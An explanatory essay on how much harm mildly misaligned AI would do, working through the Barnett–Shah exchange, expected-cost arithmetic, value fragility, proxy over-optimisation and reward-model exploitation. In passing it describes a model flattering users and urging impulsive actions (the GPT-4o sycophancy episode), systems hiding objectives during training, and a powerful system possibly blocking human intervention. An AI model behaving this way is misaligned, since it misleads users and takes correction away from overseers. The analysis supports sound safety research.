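# How Much Harm Mild AI Misalignment Would Do, and Whether a Lower Estimate Should Change Priorities

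## What was asked, and what would it mean for misalignment to cost half as much?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It arises easily because nobody can write out human values in full. Developers instead train systems on a proxy objective, an imperfect stand-in such as the minutes people spend watching videos, and a system can do very well on the proxy while serving people badly. Mild misalignment is a small difference of this kind, and most systems probably have some.

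Researchers disagree about how much harm a mildly misaligned system would do once people rely on it. Some expect nuisance and expense, much like the damage faulty products do. Others fear that a small error in a capable enough system could end human control over the future. Many people chose to work on alignment or fund it because they believed misalignment would be extremely harmful, so a lower estimate might lead some of them to switch to other causes.

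People usually quantify such a belief as an expected cost, which they calculate by multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its cost and adding the results. Someone who faces a 1% chance of losing £1,000 and a 99% chance of losing £1 has an expected cost of £10.99, and £10 of that comes from the unlikely loss. With AI, the unlikely loss is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, including a permanent loss of control to AI. Bounded harm stays below some limit well short of existential catastrophe, however long the system runs.

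Most of the harm, whatever its size, would come after deployment. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, an online discussion from the spring of 2022, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave a working definition under which a system is deployed once people give it inputs mainly to get useful outputs, rather than mainly to see what it does so they can improve it. Shah guessed, without having thought about it very hard, that if AI caused an existential catastrophe, there was about a 95% chance it would happen only after deployment. People probably watch a system less closely by then, and more than 99% of its inputs come after deployment, so a system waiting for an opportunity would most likely find one then.

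### A small error and a small harm

The phrase "slightly misaligned" can describe a system whose objective is nearly right or one that does little damage, and these are separate properties. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that places slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea. The system is misaligned because its goal is slightly undesirable, but nobody would expect it to end the world.

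Thorstad, a philosopher, uses the example against what he calls the argument from misalignment. Its first premise is that humanity will soon build and deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents. Its second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue some values to the point where success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The conclusion, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that there are values a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue to that point. Thorstad objects that "misaligned" has to change meaning between the premises. The first is easy to believe if the green tea system counts as misaligned, but the second needs a far stronger sense of the word, because it is much harder to believe that agents of that sort would disempower humanity.

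He offers two candidates. An agent exhibits *catastrophic underweighting* if it assigns significantly less disvalue to some types of human disempowerment than it should. An agent exhibits *rapid swamping* if it values some goal so strongly that a feasible amount of success at it would outweigh the disvalue of disempowering people.

Let D be the disvalue an agent places on disempowering people, w the value it places on each unit of some other goal, and N the number of units it could feasibly gain by disempowering them. Underweighting means that D is far lower than it should be. Swamping means that w × N exceeds D, which can happen even if D is exactly what a decent person would choose.

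The same product shows one way a small error can have large effects. A tiny excess in w hardly matters while N is small. For example, a green tea system that runs a single café orders a few tins too many. But suppose that the value keeps adding up cup by cup, and that the system's optimisation power (how strongly it can push the world toward the states its objective ranks highest) grows until N runs into the trillions. The same excess may then outweigh a great deal, though it may never do so if the value levels off after enough cups. Thorstad doubts that training will produce agents with such dramatic faults. However, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a mathematical study of toy models, found catastrophic outcomes possible even where researchers could enforce strong guarantees of alignment, though it did not establish that they are likely.

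The definition of mild misalignment should mention only the system's objective or behaviour and leave open how much harm results. If a slightly misaligned system were defined as one that does slight harm, then no slightly misaligned system could cause extinction, and a researcher could conclude this without examining any systems. That conclusion would not help a developer, who has to judge before deployment which systems are slightly misaligned but, on this definition, would find out only afterwards. A definition that is too narrow in the other direction has a similar problem. If someone reserves the word "misaligned" for catastrophic underweighting and rapid swamping, they will find that misalignment is nearly always dangerous, because they have already excluded the harmless cases.

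"Small" still has to be defined, and writers on the subject disagree about what to measure. Thorstad collects several definitions of misalignment. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales define it by an agent's goals, which are misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith defines it as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Leonard Dung asks whether the system's goals, values or objective function match the ones its designers wanted. An error can be small by one of these definitions and large by another. For example, a system with a nearly perfect objective may behave terribly in one rare situation. It is also possible for a system with a very odd objective to behave well for years because good behaviour happens to serve that objective.

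The target of alignment also varies. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes two ideals, takeover avoidance and social judiciousness. Supporters of takeover avoidance worry about systems that are in some sense too capable, whereas systems can fall short of social judiciousness through either competence or incompetence. Work that makes systems more competent might therefore promote social judiciousness, while people worried about takeover might object to it because it makes systems more competent. This distinction matters for any claim that "the cost of misalignment" has gone down, because everyday harms and the chance of catastrophe may have different causes. If they do, evidence that everyday harms have fallen would not show that catastrophe has become less likely.

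### The exchange of March 2022

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had published a series of written debates over the preceding months between its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and other researchers, including Shah. When the series ended, MIRI opened a thread for questions, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, and said the debaters were most likely to reply on 2 March 2022. Matthew Barnett, who works on forecasting AI, used the thread to ask alignment researchers how much each of eight imagined discoveries would change their priorities, strategy or approach to the problem. One was that AI would take off half as fast as they expected, and another was that governments or society would react twice as strongly to AI dangers.

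For the fourth discovery, Barnett asked researchers to suppose that slightly misaligned software did half as much harm, "ethically, or economically", as they had thought. Barnett also asked about the opposite discovery.

Shah responded to every item on the list, but first warned that the real effect of any such discovery would depend on the argument behind it, because a good argument would also change many of his other beliefs. He set this aside and treated each item as what he called a causal intervention, changing one quantity and following the consequences without asking what else would have to be true. If transformative AI were to arrive later than he thought, he might turn to stranger and more theoretical alignment research. If aligning a system took fewer resources, he would lean the same way, though much less. To the suggestion that misalignment would do half as much harm, he replied,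 "No effect. Averting 50% of an existential catastrophe is still really good."

Barnett found this puzzling. He assumed Shah did not think slightly misaligned software would cause extinction by default, especially if it acted alone and was economically or geographically isolated. He compared it with war, which is terrible but does not end humanity by default.

The argument here depends heavily on Barnett's conditions. Isolation is a system's separation from other AI systems, from the wider economy, or from other places. Software that acts alone cannot take part in a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a flaw or a trigger. Economically isolated software does not add to economic scale, the share of economic activity that AI systems carry out or that depends on them. These conditions describe a system's surroundings and do not bring its objective closer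 to what people intended. If a developer connects the same software to a thousand firms, the conditions no longer hold, but the error in its objective is unchanged.

Barnett and Shah were also answering different questions. Barnett's sentence began with the cost of misalignment in general and then narrowed to the cost of slightly misaligned software, by which he meant the everyday harm that ordinary, imperfect software does. Shah took the general phrase and read it as the total expected cost of misalignment, since he considered using expected cost the standard way to deal with probabilistic things. He therefore included the chance of extinction in the quantity that Barnett had halved.

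### Five ways to halve a cost

To find out what Barnett meant, Shah assumed, for the sake of argument, a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of "moderate costs but nothing terrible". He then listed five beliefs a person might hold after hearing the news and asked which one Barnett wanted him to adopt.

Shah attached no figures to the outcomes, but simple ones bring out how far apart his five readings are. Let extinction cost 1,000 units, moderate costs 1, mild costs 0.5, and a perfect world nothing. The expected cost at the start is

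0.10 × 1,000 + 0.90 × 1 = 100.9.

| Reading | Outcomes after the news | Expected cost | Fall from 100.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Extinction half as likely | 5% extinction, 95% moderate costs | 50 + 0.95 = 50.95 | 49.5% |
| (2) All misalignment half as likely | 5% extinction, 45% moderate costs, 50% perfect world | 50 + 0.45 = 50.45 | 50% |
| (3) Lesser harms half as bad | 10% extinction, 90% mild costs | 100 + 0.45 = 100.45 | 0.4% |
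| (4) Every harm half as bad | 10% an outcome half as bad as extinction, 90% mild costs | 50 + 0.45 = 50.45 | 50% |
| (5) Extinction ruled out | 100% mild costs | 0.5 | 99.5% |

Shah said that he had been imagining reading (4), in which every harm is half as bad, and that readings (1) to (3) would not have changed his actions either. He would leave alignment and work on something else only if the news ruled out extinction. He did not regard that as a halving, because it would take his probability of extinction from 10% to zero, which he called "a wild update".

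Barnett's wording is closest to reading (3), in which the lesser harms become half as bad and the chance of extinction stays the same. He said that he did not expect slightly misaligned software to cause extinction by default, and he halved his estimate of the harm it would do. On the figures above, that lowers the expected harm from misalignment by less than half a percent, so carrying on exactly as before would be at most a trivial mistake.

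Shah's "no effect" is therefore easy to defend on the reading closest to Barnett's words, but it needs more support on the reading Shah himself had in mind. On that reading, the expected harm is halved, and a person who carries on as before must believe that the remaining half still outweighs whatever else they could work on. This is quite plausible for a researcher with a vocation and few alternatives, since a career is hard to divide and only a large change would tip the choice. A funder can move money in small amounts, so a smaller change could affect its decisions, and how much it should move is a question for models of optimal spending. Shah drew a similar distinction elsewhere in the thread. He wrote that changing one's mind about the probability of doom can be useful to people who compare causes, such as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but that it mattered little for his own work.

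### The tail share

Less than half a percent sounds like a fact about misalignment, but it comes from the figures that went in. A general formula separates the two. Let extinction have probability p and cost E, and let the lesser outcome have probability q and cost M. The expected cost is

C = pE + qM.

The tail share, T, is the fraction of the expected cost that comes from the rare, worst outcomes. Here it is

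T = pE / C,

so the lesser outcome contributes the rest: qM = (1 − T)C. Halving M takes qM/2 off the total, which is (1 − T)C/2. Dividing by C gives the proportional fall:

fall = (1 − T) / 2.

In the starting case T is 100/100.9, or 99.1%, and the fall is 0.9%/2, a little over 0.4%, as in the table.

Now suppose extinction costs 10 instead of 1,000 and everything else stays the same. The expected cost starts at 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, of which extinction contributes only 53%. Halving the lesser harms reduces the total to 1.45, or by about 24%. The software and the news about it are the same in both cases. Someone who thinks extinction is 1,000 times as bad as a moderate outcome is right to ignore that news, but someone who thinks it is only ten times as bad has almost a quarter less reason to worry.

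The formula also limits how much good news about the lesser harms can reduce the total expected cost. Halving those harms can never cut the total by more than half, and eliminating them cuts it by only 1 − T, which is 0.9% in the original case. If the tail share T is above one half, no improvement confined to the lesser harms can halve the expected cost. With a 10% probability of extinction, T passes one half once extinction is more than nine times as bad as the lesser outcome. So if we use Shah's starting probabilities and treat extinction as 1,000 times as bad, Barnett's supposition (slightly misaligned software costs half as much) and Shah's version of it (the expected cost of misalignment halves) cannot both be true unless the news also lowers the expected cost of extinction.

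A rough way to check which figure for extinction is more reasonable is to count only the roughly eight billion people now alive. If extinction is ten times as bad as a moderate outcome, the moderate outcome is as bad as 800 million deaths, which nobody would describe as "nothing terrible". At a ratio of 1,000, it is as bad as eight million deaths, which is still much worse than the phrase suggests. Longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, would also count the loss of all the generations that extinction would prevent, and so would put the ratio far higher. Barnett's "ethically, or economically" matters here because a purely economic account, in which lost output is the only loss and distant years count for little, will give a smaller ratio than an ethical account that includes future people. But a ratio as low as ten is hard to reach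 on either account if "moderate" keeps its usual meaning.

The probability of extinction is the less settled of the two inputs, and it affects the tail share just as much. In each row below, the remaining probability goes to a moderate outcome with a cost of 1.

| Probability of extinction | Cost of extinction | Tail share | Fall when the lesser harms halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 99.1% | 0.4% |
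| 10% | 100 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 10 | 52.6% | 23.7% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 91.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.2% | 45.4% |

Shah's 10% was an illustration. In the same thread he was asked for the year by which artificial general intelligence had a 10% chance of arriving, and for the probability of doom if it came in that year. He answered 2030 and 20%. At 20%, with extinction counted as 1,000 times worse than a moderate outcome, halving the lesser harms lowers the total by 0.2%. A sceptic would start much further down the table. Thorstad notes that doubts about the likelihood of catastrophe may make it relatively more attractive to work on poverty, global health or climate change. In the formula, those doubts lower p. With the same weight on extinction, news about everyday misalignment is close to irrelevant for somebody who puts p at 10%, but somebody who puts p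 at one in a thousand should take it seriously.

If the lesser harms are less severe, the tail share rises. With extinction at 10 and a probability of 10%, halving the lesser harms raises the tail share from 53% to 69%. Less is at stake overall, but a larger share of it lies in the worst outcome, so someone who keeps working on alignment after such news has reason to spend more of their time on catastrophe and less on everyday faults.

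### Whether extinction stands apart

All of this divides possible futures into extinction and everything else. Barnett thought that division was reasonable, but he pointed out that someone could see the badness of extinction as continuous with that of outcomes short of it, which would complicate matters.

Shah was happy to use continuous costs, as long as "half the cost" meant half the expected cost over one's whole probability distribution for the future. One simple way to do this, he wrote, is to halve the probability of every world that contains any misalignment and give the freed probability to worlds in which misalignment costs nothing. This is reading (2) with any number of levels of harm. The chance of extinction falls from 10% to 5%, and Shah knew from that alone that he would keep working on alignment. His choices within the field wouldn't change either, because they depended on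 how likely the various failures were relative to one another, and halving all the probabilities keeps those ratios the same.

This reply holds up as a claim about expected harm, but it answers the worry about continuity by assuming that the harm in every misaligned world shrinks at the same rate. Barnett's supposition doesn't justify that assumption. Evidence about slightly misaligned software may apply fully to small harms, partly to serious ones and not at all to the worst. The general version of the formula allows for this, because total expected harm falls by the average of the separate reductions, with each level of harm weighted by its share of the total.

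Suppose there are three grades of outcome: a 10% chance of extinction, scored at 1,000 units of harm; a 20% chance of severe and lasting damage, at 100; and a 70% chance of moderate harm, at 1. The expected harm is 100 + 20 + 0.7 = 120.7. If the news halves only the moderate harm, the total falls by 0.3%. If it also halves the severe damage, the total falls by 8.6%. If it halves all three, the total falls by half, and Shah's picture is right. Barnett's question therefore has more force when outcomes are continuous than when they are sorted into two groups, though on these figures extinction still accounts for most of the expected harm.

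There is some support for thinking in grades. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outside observers might detect a loss of control over AI, prefers to treat loss of control as a matter of degree, varying in severity and over time, and cites a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. A chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails would technically count as a case. Older literature, according to the study, mainly treated loss of control as a threshold, with a system either under human control or not. But a graded scale does not show how much worse each level is than the one below. The top level could be twice as bad as the next or a thousand times as bad, and the tail share depends on that spacing. It also matters how far up the scale a system with only a slight error in its objective can get.

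## Does a slightly wrong objective do only slight harm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) is an influential source of the fear that a small error could ruin everything. He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. Human value has many parts, and he thought that losing just one could sometimes make the future worthless. His best-known example is boredom. A powerful mind that cares about nearly everything people care about, but lacks their dislike of repetition, might find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time. He also imagined a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't mind whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels as if it has helped a friend when it hasn't. Yudkowsky did not think every omission would be this bad, only that more than one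 would.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines fragility more broadly, as the tendency of slightly different value systems to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The definition covers values that are a little too strong or too weak, as well as values that are missing. It also makes fragility depend on how hard a system optimises.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk means existential risk), objected that Yudkowsky's examples set a whole component of human value to zero. A system that learns from a lot of data seems more likely to get many things slightly wrong than to miss one completely. Grace compared values with faces, which are "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A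 child drawing a face from memory might, just as someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. She guessed that the plan in 2009 was closer to writing values down than to learning them from data.

Grace also argued that human values are a region rather than a point, because people would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection. If an AI system's values fell inside that region, a future it shaped would be no worse in expectation than one shaped by some other person. The acceptable region may be larger than that, since incentives keep most badly motivated people from doing much damage, though she expected incentives to work less well on very capable systems. Alignment would then only need to be close enough, but nobody knows how close that is. She could not describe a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) that was close enough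 to a human one to come out of extensive training but would still be disastrous. She asked, for example, whether it would really be a disaster if a system valued satisfaction slightly more relative to joy than it should.

Her argument excludes systems that hide their real objectives during training, whose values could be almost anything. It is also less reassuring if different people's values would lead to very different futures under strong optimisation. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) describes moral views that all recommend giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, but that recommend wildly different worlds when taken to extremes.

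The comparison with faces also has a weakness, because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a strong optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. A closer comparison would be searching all possible images for the one a face detector rates most face-like, which might not look like a face at all. Whether a small error stays small therefore depends on where the error is and how hard the system searches, and both can be defined precisely.

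### Closeness in every state

Score every possible state of the world from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). Let f(x) be the value people place on state x, and g(x) the score the proxy objective gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than e, in any state. Call the state people like best b, and the state with the highest proxy score c. A perfect optimiser picks c, and

f(c) ≥ g(c) − e ≥ g(b) − e ≥ f(b) − 2e.

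The proxy overrates c by at most e, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because no state has a higher proxy score than c, and the third because the proxy underrates b by at most e. The system's choice is therefore worse than the best state by at most 2e. If e is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1, however powerful the system is. If the system falls short of the highest proxy score by s, the loss is at most 2e + s.

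Grace's example of joy and satisfaction fits this case. Suppose human value is a weighted sum of joy, satisfaction and other things, each scored from 0 to 1, and a system gives satisfaction 0.02 too much weight and joy 0.02 too little. Each state's total score is then off by at most 0.02, so the loss is at most 0.04, even if the system reshapes the whole universe. The online essay *On the fragility of values* similarly concludes that values are reasonably robust once someone has spelled them out fully, but fragile while they are being defined.

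The guarantee depends on the limits of the scale. If the value the green tea system places on tea grows without limit, no e is large enough to cover it. The units also matter. On a scale that runs from an empty universe to the best future humanity could have, a loss of 0.1 is a tenth of the difference between the two, so a bounded harm need not be small.

The biggest difficulty is the phrase "in any state". Developers test systems on samples, which give evidence about the average error or how often errors occur. Suppose a proxy agrees with human value in 999,999 states out of a million, but gives the highest score to the worst state. Its average error is at most one in a million, yet a perfect optimiser would still choose the worst state.

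### One wrong state

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Winter Cross and colleagues, presents a general theory of cases like this. In their model, researchers train an agent until its objective passes some test of similarity to human value, and then deploy it. An optimiser is a rule that takes the agent's objective (the proxy), a starting set of probabilities for the states of the world, and a number k for optimisation power, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the expected proxy score never falls, and as k grows without limit, all the probability moves to the states where the proxy score is highest.

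They call a proxy catastrophic if expected human value then falls to the lowest level possible in any state. This must happen for every optimiser and every set of starting probabilities, so a proxy that ruins the world under some optimisers but improves it under others does not count. They also define a partial version, in which human value ends up no higher than a chosen level, η.

In one example, two trains are approaching a railway junction, and an agent controls a switch for each. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The agent's objective matches these values except that it assigns 1.0 to the crash.

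The paper's standard example of an optimiser is the Boltzmann optimiser. It multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × g(x)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table below gives the results when the four outcomes start with equal chances. The last column shows what the same optimiser would achieve with the correct objective.

| Power (k) | Chance that both go straight | Chance of a crash | Expected proxy score | Expected human value | Human value with the correct objective |
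|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 28% | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 26% | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.90 |

At power 1, the wrong objective lowers expected human value from 0.50 to 0.49, which would be hard to notice, although the correct objective would have raised it to 0.61. At power 10, the wrong objective lowers it to 0.26. Someone who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement.

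An error in one outcome out of four is not small. But ten switches have 1,024 possible settings and twenty have more than a million, so a single wrong setting soon becomes a very rare error, and Cross and colleagues point out that a test strict enough to exclude it becomes impractical. The power needed to reach the crash grows much more slowly. Suppose the crash scores 1.0 and every other setting scores 0.9. The crash becomes as likely as all the other settings together at a power of about 11 with two switches, 69 with ten and 139 with twenty. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings to check but adds only about seven to the power needed.

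The paper's first theorem (4.1) covers worlds with finitely many states, none of which people regard as perfect. Suppose the test allows the objective to disagree with human value in up to a fraction β of the states. A catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β is large enough to allow one wrong state, so only a test that allows no errors excludes every catastrophic proxy.

A catastrophic proxy is easier to rule out when people would be completely happy with many different states. If people assign at least three different values to states, then by Theorem 4.2 a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. If 20 out of 100 states are perfect, the proxy must be wrong about at least 21 states, so a test that allows only 20 errors will exclude it.

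Theorem 5.1 deals with continuous worlds, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. A proxy passes the test if errors larger than α, a tolerance the researchers choose, turn up with probability less than β. For any α and β above zero, a catastrophic proxy can pass. One such proxy matches human value, apart from some minor adjustments and a narrow spike at the worst state that rises to the highest possible score. If the spike is thin enough, random testing will almost never land on it, but a strong enough optimiser will end up at its tip. If the researchers could rule out errors larger than α everywhere, the earlier guarantee would return and the loss would be at most 2α.

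Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training tends to produce them. They describe the spiked proxy as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. To calculate how likely a catastrophe is, they would need to know how often training produces each possible objective. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which might make isolated spikes less likely. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so they could not derive a probability from this evidence without stronger assumptions.

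Grace's point about faces suggests that training on plenty of data rarely produces grotesque errors. But neither side has established how often training produces an objective whose highest-scoring state is terrible. A strong optimiser needs only one such state to do great harm, so the error rate in ordinary outputs may be weak evidence of how often training produces one.

### Objectives that leave something out

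Developers often leave things out of an objective because they can't measure them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world in which people care about several attributes and a robot's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at some point raising one means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

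They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective. True value is the sum of the scores on these four things, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100.

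Suppose the site starts with 3 on each measured attribute and 6 on each of the others, for a total of 18, and no score can go below zero. The best possible arrangement is 5 on each, for a total of 20. The system may well pass through this arrangement, but it will continue because its objective keeps rising. The site therefore improves at first, but it ends with about 7.1 on each measured attribute and zero on both diversity and well-being, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

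Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its minimum value. If one were above its minimum, the system could still raise its score by taking resources from that attribute. How much harm this does depends largely on how low the minimums are. In the recommender example they are zero, which caps the loss.

The harm can grow without limit if changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall a very long way. Suppose true value is well-being plus the square root of revenue, and each unit of revenue reduces well-being by one unit. A site that starts with 100 units of well-being and no revenue has a value of 100. At 100 units of revenue, its value is 10, and if well-being can't go below zero, the damage stops there. If well-being has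 no floor, 10,000 units of revenue bring the value to −9,800, and it can keep falling because each extra unit of revenue adds less value than the one before, while each unit of well-being lost takes away the same amount.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the same model covers only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy might instead include everything people care about but combine it too simply, for instance by adding things up without weighting them. It might also track something people don't care about at all, because it usually goes along with something they do. This limits what we can learn from the model about mild misalignment, since an objective that omits community well-being is arguably badly wrong already. Slightly wrong weights are a much better example of a small error.

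Cross and colleagues took up Neth's suggestion and studied agents that care about every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates. In their example, a restaurant agent trained to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction could spend its whole budget on cheap ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely. An outcome is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. By Theorem 6.1, some proxy of this kind will push human value down to η exactly when people value some efficient outcome at η or less. But the theorem allows arbitrarily lopsided trade-off rates. If the rates are only slightly wrong and the attributes have limits, the 2e guarantee applies and the restaurant agent's choice will be nearly as good as the best one.

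Neth also thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell chose the wrong condition for failure. Their condition on changes to the world can hold even when optimising the proxy does good. In one of his examples, a system maximises happiness and ignores beauty, yet total value rises from 4 to about 4.25 because beauty soon reaches its minimum. The condition also rules out any scale of value with a worst possible point, although proxies can clearly fail on such a scale.

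Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its floor today and every possible world in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Neth finds it plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. But the condition does not imply a large loss, and his results concern only the long run. It holds in the recommender example, where people lose 3.9 out of 18.

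### Errors with heavy tails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* treats it as a single mechanism that also operates in government and evolution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a well-studied case in AI, developers use people's ratings to train a reward model that scores a language model's outputs, and then train the language model to get high scores. As Neth notes, Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that over-optimisation occurs in this training too.

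To limit the problem, developers often penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, finds that this penalty does not solve the problem when the reward has heavy-tailed errors. Cross and colleagues describe catastrophic over-optimisation as likely under the conditions the paper identifies.

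An error is light-tailed if large values become rare very quickly, as with people's heights. It is heavy-tailed if very large values turn up more often than that, as with people's wealth. Suppose that the chance of the reward model overrating an ordinary output by more than t points is 1/t², for any t above 1. One output in a trillion is then overrated by more than a million points. Now suppose the language model learns to produce such outputs once in every thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as it did before. Its average reward rises by more than 1,000 points. The KL divergence is

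0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / (1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 0.02,

which is tiny, because 99.9% of the model's behaviour has not changed. If it goes further out into the tail, it can get an even higher reward at an even smaller divergence. People gain nothing from any of this unless the overrated outputs also happen to be better, and if those outputs are harmful, they lose.

The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the most a model can gain from them at a divergence of 0.02 is about 0.2 points. A high reward is also more likely to reflect real quality. For example, if quality and error are unrelated and follow identical bell curves centred on zero, an output with a reward of 10 has, on average, 5 points of quality and 5 of error. If only the error is heavy-tailed, an extremely high reward is almost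 entirely error. This reasoning assumes that error and quality are unrelated, and light tails would help much less if the worst outputs had the biggest errors.

Even then, light tails protect people only while the system stays fairly close to its original behaviour. In the railway example, no score can be wrong by more than 1, so the tail is extremely light, but the crash still becomes almost certain at power 100.

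### Weak optimisation and correction in time

Developers can rarely confirm that an objective is close to human value everywhere, or that its errors have light tails. Harm can stay bounded even with a bad objective if the system optimises weakly enough or if people correct it soon enough.

Cross and colleagues recommend studying designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring few per cent of available actions instead of always taking the top one. If it uses the top 1%, no action is more than 100 times as likely as under a purely random choice. Suppose a junction has twenty two-way switches, and a wrong objective gives the highest score to the one combination of settings that causes a crash. A random choice would cause the crash about once in a million decisions, the quantilizer about once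 in 10,000, and a perfect maximiser every time. The quantilizer limits the expected harm from each decision, but the total still grows with use. After 10,000 such decisions, the expected number of crashes is about one.

Grace thinks the market may favour weaker optimisers. Such a system could help make a shop profitable as a competent manager would, without pursuing profit by every means available. If strong maximisers cause trouble whenever users specify goals imperfectly, users have a reason to avoid them. But she expects companies to choose more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

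Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies within their model. One is to limit the robot's impact so that it leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any increase in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real improvement. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6 each, the two measured attributes could rise to about 3.7 each, and the total would rise from 18 to 19.5 instead of falling to 14.1. But designers would have to protect many attributes, including some they haven't thought of.

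The other remedy is continued human input. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. If the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But if it takes resources from omitted attributes only as needed to improve the ones in its objective, people can choose the attributes that currently matter most, let the robot improve them for a short time, and choose again. Each step is guaranteed to help as long as the robot doesn't change the world much between checks. Using both remedies together leads to the best possible state.

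Neth doubts that people could do this in practice, because they would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests that people instead stop when things get worse and try to find a better proxy, since they often have a rough sense of whether things are improving overall. This might not lead to the best outcome, or to any improvement if things get worse from the start, but it would prevent a long decline. He adds that institutions sometimes have legal or other reasons to keep pursuing a target that has stopped working.

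This approach suits the recommender much better than the railway. With the recommender, well-being declines slowly enough for people to notice and intervene. With the railway, the warning at power 1 is a drop of 0.01 in expected value, and nobody can reverse a crash. The approach also assumes that the system lets people intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require this for their remedy, but a powerful system with an objective of its own might not allow it.

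## What have slightly misaligned systems done so far?

In at least one case, people corrected a slightly wrong objective within days of deploying it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This excessive eagerness to please is usually called sycophancy, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

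The cause was a change in the proxy objective. OpenAI trains its models to score well on several reward signals at once, so the weight on each signal matters. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is close to Grace's case of an objective that includes the right things with slightly wrong weights.

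OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the flaw, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

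The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted around five days.

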